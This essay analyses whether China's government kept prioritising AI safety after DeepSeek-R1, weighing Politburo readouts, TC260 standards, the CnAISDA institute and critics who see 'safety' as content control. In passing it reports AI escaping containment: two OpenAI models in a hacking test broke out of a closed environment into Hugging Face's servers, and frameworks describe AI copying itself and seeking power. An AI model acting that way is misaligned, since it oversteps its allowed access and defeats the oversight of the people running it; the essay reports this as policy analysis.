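# Concordia AI's case that Chinese AI policy kept its safety focus after DeepSeek

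## What does Concordia AI claim about China after DeepSeek?

Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and reports in English on Chinese AI policy. In yearly reports, a newsletter and an op-ed in TIME magazine, its staff have argued that China's government treats AI safety as a priority, and that it continued to do so after January 2025, when the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek turned attention to growth and competition. The dispute over this claim is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier risks are the severe dangers of these models, chiefly that they could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks, or that people could lose the ability to direct, correct or stop them (loss of control).

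The claim matters outside China because American opponents of AI regulation often point to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives two examples. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 to tell President Trump that America must win an "AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI.

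### DeepSeek-R1 and the policy cycle

DeepSeek, a start-up connected to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its model R1 in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. R1 performed about as well as the most advanced American models, and it was open-weight, so anyone could download its trained parameters, run them and alter them. A province or a hospital could now build on a strong domestic model without paying to train one. China's economy was weak and the country was competing with the United States, so observers had good reason to expect its leaders to press for faster adoption and put off work on safety.

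Singer and Sheehan (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, give a more complicated forecast. They trace a cycle in Chinese AI policy since 2017, in which leaders regulate lightly and use technology to drive growth when they feel technologically vulnerable, then tighten control when they feel strong.

The "Go-Go Era" (2017 to early 2020) began with a national plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The science ministry took the lead, local governments competed with subsidies, and China's share of global equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017. Leaders believed China was still catching up, and they imposed few rules.

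By the "Crackdown Era" (2020 to late 2022), Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, so China seemed able to regulate strictly without serious economic harm. Regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of AI services, wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, largely to protect the Party's control of information.

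ChatGPT's release in November 2022 ended that confidence and opened the "Catch-Up Era" (late 2022 to early 2025). The United States had just restricted exports of advanced chips, China's growth fell to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. In April 2023 the CAC proposed generative AI rules that required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no developer could have guaranteed. Chinese scholars objected in print, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the CAC issued a softer version in July. The government also put off a comprehensive AI law.

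R1 began what Singer and Sheehan call the "Crossroads Era". In their view, technological confidence and economic growth had until then pushed policy in the same direction. Now China's AI companies looked strong but its economy looked weak, with venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups down by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. Confidence favoured control while economic weakness favoured leniency, and Singer and Sheehan found signs of both. Officials promoted "AI+", a campaign to spread AI through traditional industries, and Liaoning province set a target of a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027. But regulators also required labels on AI-generated content, and some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to surrender their passports. Singer and Sheehan also noted that officials were growing more concerned about frontier safety, and declined to predict which pressure would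 prove stronger.

Their cycle rests on only three completed eras, and the first fits it loosely. Growth held at about 6.5 percent in that era, yet regulation stayed light, which suggests that leaders' technological confidence matters more than the state of the economy. A larger problem with using the cycle to judge Concordia AI's claim is that "control" in this history mostly means control of content and companies. Stricter rules after R1 could be the next turn of the cycle, with no added concern about biological weapons or loss of control over AI. Nor does a campaign for adoption prove that officials stopped worrying about those risks.

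### Concordia AI and its position

Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia AI. Tse studied at Tsinghua University. Before turning to AI governance, Tse worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a contributor profile from a Singapore conference on AI. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview from autumn 2025, Tse recalled advising OpenAI around 2019 on the release of its early language models.

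The organisation's main publication is *State of AI Safety in China*, which first appeared in October 2023, shortly before the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. New editions followed in 2024, 2025 and July 2026. They cover government policy, technical research, company practice, expert opinion and diplomacy. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, had reached its 31st regular issue by the end of October 2026. Since 2025 the organisation has also run the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, a recurring series of tests on leading Chinese and foreign models.

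*The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) gives the fullest statement about Concordia AI's funding. It describes Concordia AI as independent and says that no government or political group is affiliated with it or funds it. It also discloses consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and says that none of this work was related to the report. It doesn't name the companies or give the amounts.

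Concordia AI also takes part in much of what it describes. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that Concordia AI's staff sit on national standards committees, advise government bodies and help AI companies write safety frameworks. Concordia AI wrote a framework for managing frontier risks with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and later listed it as a sign of Chinese progress. It holds its own safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which its newsletter covers. By 2024 it was deputy chief expert of the safety governance committee in the AI Industry Alliance, the body through which Chinese companies signed voluntary safety pledges that December.

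These roles give Concordia AI access that few foreign analysts have. They also give it reasons to present the work as important and to stay on good terms with the officials and companies it assesses. But Concordia AI also reports unfavourable findings. Zhou, Ng and Tse found that Chinese developers had apparently done little about frontier risks, and that DeepSeek's paper on an earlier model, V2, did not discuss testing against any safety benchmark. They also found it difficult to verify Ant Group's statement that nearly 20 percent of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics. Concordia AI's factual findings therefore deserve weight, but its judgements of how much a measure matters need a second source.

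### The argument in TIME

Tse's op-ed, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, appeared in TIME on 13 August 2025. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Many people in American policy and technology circles believe that China does not care about AI safety, and infer that the United States cannot afford to regulate.
2. Chinese leaders see safety as a condition of speed. At Davos in January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI without safeguards to a car whose driver cannot trust the brakes.
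3. AI safety has become a political priority. President Xi Jinping warned of "unprecedented" risks at a study session of the Politburo in April 2025, and the National Emergency Response Plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks.
4. Regulators act on that priority. They require safety assessments before companies release generative AI, they recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market, and China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years together.
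5. Researchers are moving in the same direction, with more than twice as many Chinese technical papers on frontier safety as a year earlier.
6. The belief in step 1 is therefore false, and the United States has no excuse for neglecting safety or for letting official talks with China lapse after their single meeting in May 2024.

Steps 2 to 5 are factual, and later sections examine them. The argument also assumes, though Tse doesn't say so, that the "safety" in Chinese plans, rules and product removals is the same thing that Americans accuse China of neglecting. Otherwise, every fact on the list could be true and the accusation could still stand. The final step also goes beyond the facts. If the evidence holds, it can remove one common excuse for not regulating, but Americans may accept all of it and still fear losing a race to a careful rival, or reject it and favour regulation for domestic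 reasons.

In the op-ed, Tse disputes the charge that China does not care about AI safety. A few serious measures would rebut that charge, whenever the government took them. The claim that China's safety focus survived DeepSeek is narrower and harder to establish, because it requires comparing policy before and after January 2025. Concordia AI's staff make that case piecemeal. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), their first newsletter after R1, covered January to March 2025. It reported Ding's warning, company safety commitments, plans for technical standards that included frontier risks, and the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The *Special Edition* on the July 2025 World AI Conference reported on an international action plan with detailed safety proposals, but called the plan's implementation unclear. The 2026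 report describes a shift in official concern from what AI systems can say to what they can do, according to a September 2026 column by Catherine Thorbecke in Jewish World Review.

Concordia AI's overall claim in these publications is that officials kept frontier safety on the agenda through 2025 and 2026 and became more specific about it, while also promoting AI for growth. Tse acknowledged the push for growth on The Cognitive Revolution, where he described the government's August 2025 AI+ plan as a blueprint for using AI across the economy and noted that it does not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

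### What *anquan* means

Much of the disagreement depends on the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". For AI, Zhou, Ng and Tse use "safety" for harm that AI systems may cause through accidents or misuse, and "security" for attacks on the systems themselves. Where a Chinese text is ambiguous, they translate the term as "safety/security".

In policy texts, "safety" can also cover political stability and the control of content, and critics consider this third sense the decisive one. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) welcomes dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that the Party's political goals remain central, and that key parts of the official idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) reports that in September 2026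 China's minister of state security still listed a threat to the security of the political regime among six principal risks of AI. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC), cites research finding that technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements.

The same document may therefore cover both loss of control and forbidden speech. Tse replies that the government now groups AI with biological security and natural disasters, which would make little sense if it saw AI only as a content problem. That is a fair inference about how officials classify AI, but it doesn't show how much of the resulting work goes to frontier risks.

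### How policy is made, and where it stood in 2024

Chinese AI policies differ in legal force. Party directives are at the top and set priorities, but they are not laws. Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that local officials, investors and companies study these directives and shift resources accordingly, though they may interpret them differently. Binding regulations come next. In a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI described three, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services. They require developers to register their models with the government and to assess the models' safety themselves. China has no general AI law, and *AI Safety in China #21* reported that the legislative plans for 2025 did not prioritize one.

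Voluntary standards are less binding than regulations, but the two overlap because the compulsory self-assessments largely follow a technical document from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. That document, issued in February 2024, advised developers to watch for deception, self-replication and misuse for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, but set no concrete tests for these dangers. The first draft of a national standard based on it, in May, omitted the dangers altogether. Ng argued that regulators could add such tests to the existing self-assessments if they became worried enough. Company pledges are the weakest commitments because no regulator enforces them.

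Two documents from 2024 provide a baseline for comparison. In July, the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee that sets economic and social direction for years ahead, called for an oversight system to ensure AI safety. The official study materials, which Xi co-edited, urged forward-looking prevention, grouped AI safety with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, and referred favourably to the EU's AI legislation and the international safety summits. Ng considered this one of the strongest public signs of concern among China's top leaders. In September, TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework, which discussed frontier risks at length, including the possibility of AI becoming uncontrollable.

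Singer and Sheehan note that months passed after the plenum without clear signs of a government-connected safety institution. Just before R1's release, China had a high-level directive on AI safety and an official document that named frontier risks, but its binding rules included no specific tests for those risks.

### Two tests for the evidence

Whether a policy counts as coming before or after DeepSeek-R1 depends more on when officials decided it than on when they published it. A rule that they settled in 2024 and published in 2025 belongs to the baseline. When ministries carried out an instruction from the Third Plenum in 2025, they showed that nobody had cancelled the work, which is some evidence of continuity. A new decision by leaders who already knew what DeepSeek had achieved is stronger evidence.

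An item of evidence may concern frontier risks or other kinds of *anquan*. Content rules, data protection and labels for synthetic images may be worthwhile, and they are evidence that China regulates AI, but they reveal little about whether its government is preparing for AI-assisted biological attacks or loss of control. If a document covers both subjects, the test is whether its passages on frontier risks oblige anyone to do something.

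## Did China's leaders keep stressing safety?

On 25 April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, the Politburo, made up of the Communist Party's 24 top officials, held its second study session on AI. The first was in October 2018. The Politburo holds study sessions on various subjects about every six weeks. Members hear a lecture by an expert and a speech by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary. The sessions don't make law, but they show officials across the country which subjects the leadership considers important. The public sees only a readout, the summary that the state news agency Xinhua publishes afterwards.

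### What Xi said in April 2025

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the full readout into English as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The three demands in the headline are self-reliance, a strong orientation towards applications, and the "orderly development" of AI. After an introduction, five paragraphs report Xi's instructions.

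Three of them concern development. Xi called for breakthroughs in basic theory and for mastery of advanced chips and foundational software, so that China's AI would not depend on foreign suppliers. He listed plentiful data, a complete industrial system and a large market as China's advantages. He wanted companies to lead innovation and help upgrade traditional industries, and he promised support through taxation, government procurement, finance and education.

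In the two-sentence paragraph on risk, Xi said that AI brings an unprecedented opportunity for development and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". He told officials to speed up work on laws, regulations and ethical criteria, to build systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response", and to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. In the last paragraph, on international governance, he called AI a potential "international public good", promised help to developing countries and asked for early agreement on global rules and standards.

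In the translation, the paragraphs on development have about 310 words. Those on risk and on international governance each have a little over 70, roughly a sixth of the total. The passage on risk contains no deadline, no responsible agency and no example of a risk.

### Concordia AI's reading and its rivals

Concordia AI put more weight on the wording than on the proportions. Its newsletter *AI Safety in China #20* said this was the first time the Chinese government had used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI. It also described the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response as one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level document. The 2018 readout had been vaguer, and the Third Plenum of 2024 had asked only for "oversight systems".

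The same issue contains several caveats. The main themes were familiar, and the readout did not mention generative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition and had rarely discussed large language models in public.

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI were more cautious still in *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum organised by Stanford University's DigiChina project. They pointed out that a 2021 set of ethics guidelines and the new National Emergency Response Plan already referred to similar mechanisms. They thought it "plausible—though unconfirmed" that the session had covered frontier risks. In their view, the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's approach to safety. They did call it unusual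 for such a document to give safety a whole paragraph instead of the usual sentence or two, though the paragraph is only two sentences long.

Other contributors to the forum saw mainly continuity. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the Party's message had changed while the technology had changed so much. She took the choice of lecturer as further evidence that the Politburo had no special interest in recent developments. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded that DeepSeek's success had not changed China's strategy. Loke took the emphasis on applications to mean that China hoped to win its competition with the United States through adoption rather than by reaching AGI first.

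Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute focused on the passage about chips and software, which he read as a direct response to American export controls and the fear of falling behind. He summed up the mood as "game on for AI supremacy". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment came closest to Concordia AI's position. He called the passage on risk Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date and expected regulatory action soon, but said advocates of AI safety were still a minority in Chinese technology policy.

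Toner and Singer disagree about whether anything important had changed. The readout supports Singer on tone and Toner on content. Xi used a stronger adjective and listed three kinds of system to build, but nothing in it shows that he had frontier risks in mind. Singer also expected a general AI law too soon.

An anonymous article in the newsletter ChinaTalk compared the two readouts in more detail. "Application-orientation" had moved into the headline since 2018, which suggested to the author that leaders cared more about spreading existing technology than inventing new kinds. The new language on risk surprised the author, who took it as a sign that the Party's top leaders were listening to safety-minded scientists. But the author wrote that the Third Plenum's call for safety oversight had "yet to bear any substantive fruit", and expected the leaders' actions to show how serious they were.

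Concordia AI and Singer both treated Xi's description of AI as a "global public good" as significant, and Singer traced the phrase to a statement on AI safety by Chinese and Western scientists. ChinaTalk objected that Xi had said "international", not "global", and that he was referring to the benefits of AI, whereas the scientists meant preventing its dangers. The CSET translation supports ChinaTalk on both points. The paragraph containing the phrase discusses sharing technology and agreeing on rules, and does not mention safety.

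Zheng Nanning, the Politburo's lecturer, later gave Concordia AI's reading some indirect support. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he said that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that once it controlled its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He was describing recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a more capable one. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) reports that Zheng had not previously spoken in public about frontier safety. He therefore took loss of control seriously, at least by July, though the warning took up one slide of a talk on other matters. We don't know whether he gave the Politburo the same warning in April.

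### The other signals of 2025

The study session was one of several official statements on AI that year, some of which are better evidence of DeepSeek's effect than others.

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke at Davos on 21 January, a day after R1's release. He compared safeguards to a car's brakes and warned of a "gray rhino", a Chinese expression for an obvious danger that people ignore. Concordia AI noted that officials rarely use the term, and that in finance its use had tended to accompany government action. But the danger Ding described was uncontrolled competition between countries. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, quotes the warning more fully, beginning with "If we allow this reckless competition among countries to continue". A government under American export controls also has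 an interest in saying this. Ding's staff must have prepared the speech before anyone could judge R1's effect, so it is evidence of China's position before DeepSeek's success could have changed it.

Concordia AI reported that the revised National Emergency Response Plan, published on 25 February, lists AI safety among the risks that need monitoring. The plan replaced a version from 2005, and officials are unlikely to have added AI in the five weeks between R1's release and the plan's publication.

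Three days later the Politburo held a study session on public safety, at which Xi grouped AI risks with natural disasters, industrial accidents, and food and drug safety, and called for prevention. ChinaTalk cites a professor who needed more than three months to prepare for one such session in 2013, and reports that sessions can have up to three dress rehearsals. Officials had therefore probably chosen the subject before R1's release. Xi could still have left AI out, so his decision to mention it is modest evidence of continuity.

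By the same reasoning, preparations for the April session would have begun around January, and ChinaTalk considers DeepSeek the obvious reason for the session. April's session is therefore the most likely to reflect a new decision by leaders who knew what DeepSeek had achieved. But they decided to discuss AI in general, and most of the resulting text is about building more AI.

The Government Work Report, which the premier delivers to the legislature each March, is evidence against Concordia AI's case. Officials finished it after DeepSeek released R1, and it contained new references to large models and to embodied AI (robots and other machines that act in the physical world) but nothing on AI safety. Concordia AI found this unsurprising in a document about the economy and saw a similar mix of signals in 2024, so the omission does not prove that leaders had lost interest. In the same week,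 the state planning agency's report mentioned for the first time that safety and ethics should be part of AI research and applications.

Concordia AI has sometimes read too much into the slogan "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable". In April 2025 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, that AI needed stronger risk assessment to keep it that way. Concordia AI took the phrase as a hint of concern about loss of control. But leaders had already used it in 2018, long before today's models, and in Chinese policy "controllable" may simply mean free from foreign interference.

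Opening the World AI Conference on 26 July, Premier Li Qiang said that finding a balance between development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society" (Taipei Times, 2025). Li had had time to take DeepSeek into account by then, and he still included safety in the speech. According to Concordia AI, he said much the same at the 2024 conference.

The conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. These included shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise, a system for exchanging information on threats, more research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and safety guidelines for open-source developers. The plan was far more detailed than the April readout. It came after DeepSeek, but it did not oblige the government to act, because the organisers issued it in the name of the conference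 rather than the central government, and it assigned the work to no ministry.

In August the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI+" plan, which set a target of more than 70 percent adoption for new AI devices and agents by 2027. The AI+ campaign dates from 2024, but the State Council set this target after R1's release. The target gives local officials a number to work towards, while the April instruction to build monitoring and emergency systems did not include one.

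### Loss of control in the statements of 2026

Through 2025, China's leaders talked about keeping AI "controllable" without saying what they feared. In 2026 they became more explicit. At a study session in January, Xi raised the danger of loss of control while discussing future technologies as a whole, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* reported in February that state media had since applied the phrase to AI.

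On 17 July Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in person for the first time. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) makes four points. The first is openness and growth, including support for open-source AI. The second is risk. Xi asked all countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI, to set up the monitoring, warning and emergency systems he had demanded in April 2025, and to ensure that AI is "always under human control". In the next sentence he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security, a familiar complaint about American export controls.

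Near the end, Xi said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to the official English version that MIRI quotes. Arcesati called this his first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. MIRI's quotation omits the middle of the sentence. In the Chinese text, Xi also asks governments to judge precisely how much to regulate, a request that a ministry could cite equally well for or against strict rules.

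Analysts disagreed about what the new wording reflected. Arcesati saw no clear sign that Chinese leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want. She read an essay published the day before in the Party's theory journal as pointing to a broader idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". In Lu's account, Chinese leaders treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while China's models lagged, and began to take it more seriously as they approached the frontier. That fits Singer and Sheehan's finding that technological confidence leads to tighter control. Lu left open whether the motive was strategic or opportunistic, since a country that wants to lead AI governance abroad has to show that it shares foreign concerns.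 The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) likewise links the event to Beijing's wish to promote its own approach to AI.

A week after the speech, the *Qiushi* website ran a commentary by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), about an accident at OpenAI. The American company had disclosed that two of its models, during a test of their hacking ability, broke out of a closed environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The commentary reported a growing view that loss of control is a real risk. Zhong used the accident to criticize the United States, arguing that its market-led policy pays too little attention to safety, and also faulted the European Union for regulation so strict that it hinders innovation. Zhong argued that the right response to the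 risk is to speed up governance while continuing to develop and use AI.

The strongest warning appeared in the print edition of *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The post adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

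The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan's proposals are also mild compared with the dangers the essay describes. Qing Yuan calls for safety "red lines" without saying where they should lie, and wants room for industry to experiment. The essay advises countries to build trust by first cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, so talks on loss of control would presumably come later.

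Press reports from 2026 describe a government that takes the danger more seriously but is not alarmed by it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks American researchers were warning about. Business Report's *The US and China diverge*, a summary of a New York Times article, describes a general Chinese view that AI is manageable and that its benefits outweigh its risks, but adds that the approach is changing as Chinese companies near the frontier. In line with that view, a state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

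### What a readout can show about priorities

Chinese leaders nearly always endorse development and safety together, and Ding's comparison with brakes implies that the two never really conflict. These statements can't show which aim leaders would put first if they did. The length of each passage doesn't show this either, because organising an industry can take more words than forbidding something.

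Changes in wording are more informative, because officials draft these texts carefully and reuse approved phrases for years. Between 2018 and 2026, Xi first used a general slogan about risk, then spoke of "unprecedented" risks, then named systems for monitoring and response, and finally mentioned loss of control. In April 2025 he turned to risk after three paragraphs on development, and in July 2026 it was the second of his four points. Concordia AI is right on the narrow point that leaders kept talking about safety after DeepSeek, and the evidence from 2026 is stronger than the evidence it had in 2025.

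Only choices that trade safety against other goals show how much leaders would give up for it. Releasing open-weight models is one such choice, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argued in DigiChina's 2026 forum that releasing these models becomes more dangerous as they grow more powerful. Xi still endorsed open source, which Schaefer attributed to a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Schaefer also expected stricter testing before release.

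Readouts can affect policy, but slowly. ChinaTalk notes that the industry ministry's 2021 guidance on blockchain quoted a 2019 study session on the technology. At that pace, ministries would still be turning Xi's April 2025 instructions into policy in 2027.

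## Did new institutions and standards follow?

Institutes and technical standards are better evidence than speeches are of what the government did about the risks its leaders described, because an institute needs staff and money, and a standard can change what companies have to test.

### China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that study the risks of advanced models. China presented its own version, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua and Peking universities, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Beijing Academy of AI, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an industry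 ministry think tank that also tests models.

Concordia AI described CnAISDA's launch as an attempt to strengthen China's engagement with foreign institutes. It noted that CnAISDA claimed government backing that no official had yet publicly endorsed. It also left open what CnAISDA would do inside China, how it related to government bodies and whether it could test models.

Four months later, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) used dozens of interviews to answer some of these questions in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. It appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA used Tsinghua's address and telephone number, and its website was only in English. Its name puts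 safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. The researchers thought the government had backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers in October 2025, returned to the subject. By then an official of the state planning agency had publicly confirmed the government's support for CnAISDA, but it still lacked staff, a budget and a Chinese-language website. The article described CnAISDA as a platform for engagement, which fell short of the supervision system the Third Plenum had called for in 2024.

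CnAISDA's founders had frontier risks in mind. In their launch document, they called for "early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks". France and India, by contrast, did not mention the difficulty of controlling advanced AI when they announced their own institutes that January. But the plan for CnAISDA is older than DeepSeek-R1. Singer and colleagues report that Zeng Yi, one of its leading scientists, showed a slide at the United Nations in September 2024 with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", almost exactly CnAISDA's Chinese name. The launch shows that officials let existing work continue after R1, which is modest evidence for Concordia AI's claim.

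CnAISDA's position in 2026 is unclear. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted in September 2025 that a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance abroad. A year later, official guidance on AI safety named that organisation as a platform for international cooperation. But CnAISDA's members have gained influence within China, as Singer and colleagues expected. In March 2026, two people featured on CnAISDA's website, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Wei Kai of CAICT, became chair and vice-chair of a new group that drafts China's AI safety standards.

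### How many of the new standards concern frontier risks?

Tse wrote in TIME that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined. The comparison covers AI standards of every kind, so even if it is accurate, it doesn't show how many concern frontier risks.

The standards from those months that matter most to developers do not address frontier risks. On 25 April 2025, the day of the Politburo's study session on AI, the Standardization Administration of China released three national standards on generative AI security. They cover basic requirements for AI services, training data, and the human labelling of that data. *AI Safety in China #21* reported that all three deal with risks in models already in use. The drafters did not restore the passage on frontier risks that they had dropped in 2024.

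A six-month count also depends on when long projects finish. The drafters had published versions of these three standards about a year earlier, long before R1. The rise in output shows that work on standards continued, but much of the increase may reflect decisions made in 2024.

### What TC260 planned and advised

In January 2025, TC260 published a draft list of 24 current and future AI safety standards, some of which address frontier risks. Concordia AI found that the list included approved and unfinished standards on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and proposals for new ones on loss of control, alignment and the safety of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). One proposal was a guide to building "guardrails" against loss of control, though it was unclear whether anyone had begun to write it. In March, a separate committee under the industry ministry published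 its own draft plan, which included interpretability and risk classification and set a deadline of two to three years.

TC260 published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. The first version, from 2024, had already discussed an AI that might become uncontrollable. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, identify several additions:

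- **Weapons.** TC260 warned that extremist groups could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of training data.
- **Loss of control.** People should keep the final decision at critical stages, and developers should build in "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations.
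- **Open-weight models.** TC260 acknowledged that criminals could turn them into "malicious models", but offered little in response beyond better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.
- **Grading.** Regulators should rate an AI system by its level of intelligence, its use and the scale on which people use it.

The Straits Times adds that the new version described a sudden "leap" in intelligence, after which an AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The new version also made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, called the shift towards keeping technology under human control a "major leap", according to China Daily.

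A week later TC260 issued a guide to emergency response, on which Xi had asked for action in April. It sorts incidents into harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, grades them on four levels, and sets out how companies should prepare, contain the damage and report to regulators. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* presents the guide as a basis officials could build on later. It also notes that the guide mentions AI-assisted hacking only briefly and omits loss of control and other forms of dangerous misuse. The guide's most severe example is large-scale misinformation that threatens national security.

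None of these documents is binding. Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese officials to turn such guidance into standards and rules faster than American officials would. Ten days after publishing the new framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on grading. But it has moved faster on some of the 24 items in its January plan than on others. By October 2025 it had finished some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content, while guardrails were still on its list of drafting priorities in April 2026.

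### The content-control objection

Alex Colville of the China Media Project argued in the summer of 2025 that foreigners were misreading what Chinese institutions mean by AI safety. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of Carnegie, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, had all seen signs that Chinese and Western views were converging. Singer's evidence included the voluntary safety pledges of December 2024. Colville countered that the three generative AI standards were a better guide to what the signatories meant by safety.

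The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" such as "undermining national unity and social stability". Developers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. Colville examined sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standards had helped to write. In these questions, advocacy of human rights could count as a threat to state power, and academic research or public art could count as terrorism and extremism.

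Officials had been preparing the standards since at least February 2024, and ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledges contributed to them. Colville inferred that these companies understood "safety" in the Party's sense when they signed. He also questioned three approved Chinese chatbots. When he asked for exchange programmes on Uyghur culture, the models from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI named none and praised the government's work instead. He argued that an AI that helps an authoritarian state shape public opinion is itself a catastrophic risk, and that a model could therefore pass every Chinese test and still be unsafe by the standards of a free society.

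The three standards took effect on 1 November 2025. They are formally "recommended", but *AI Safety in China #21* describes them as requirements in practice, because companies must submit their test questions and other evidence when they register a service. It is awkward for Concordia AI's case that the document companies have to satisfy puts political content first and leaves out frontier risks, while the documents that cover frontier risks are optional. According to Concordia AI, the state think tank CAICT found in November 2025 that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with China's laws, policies and values.

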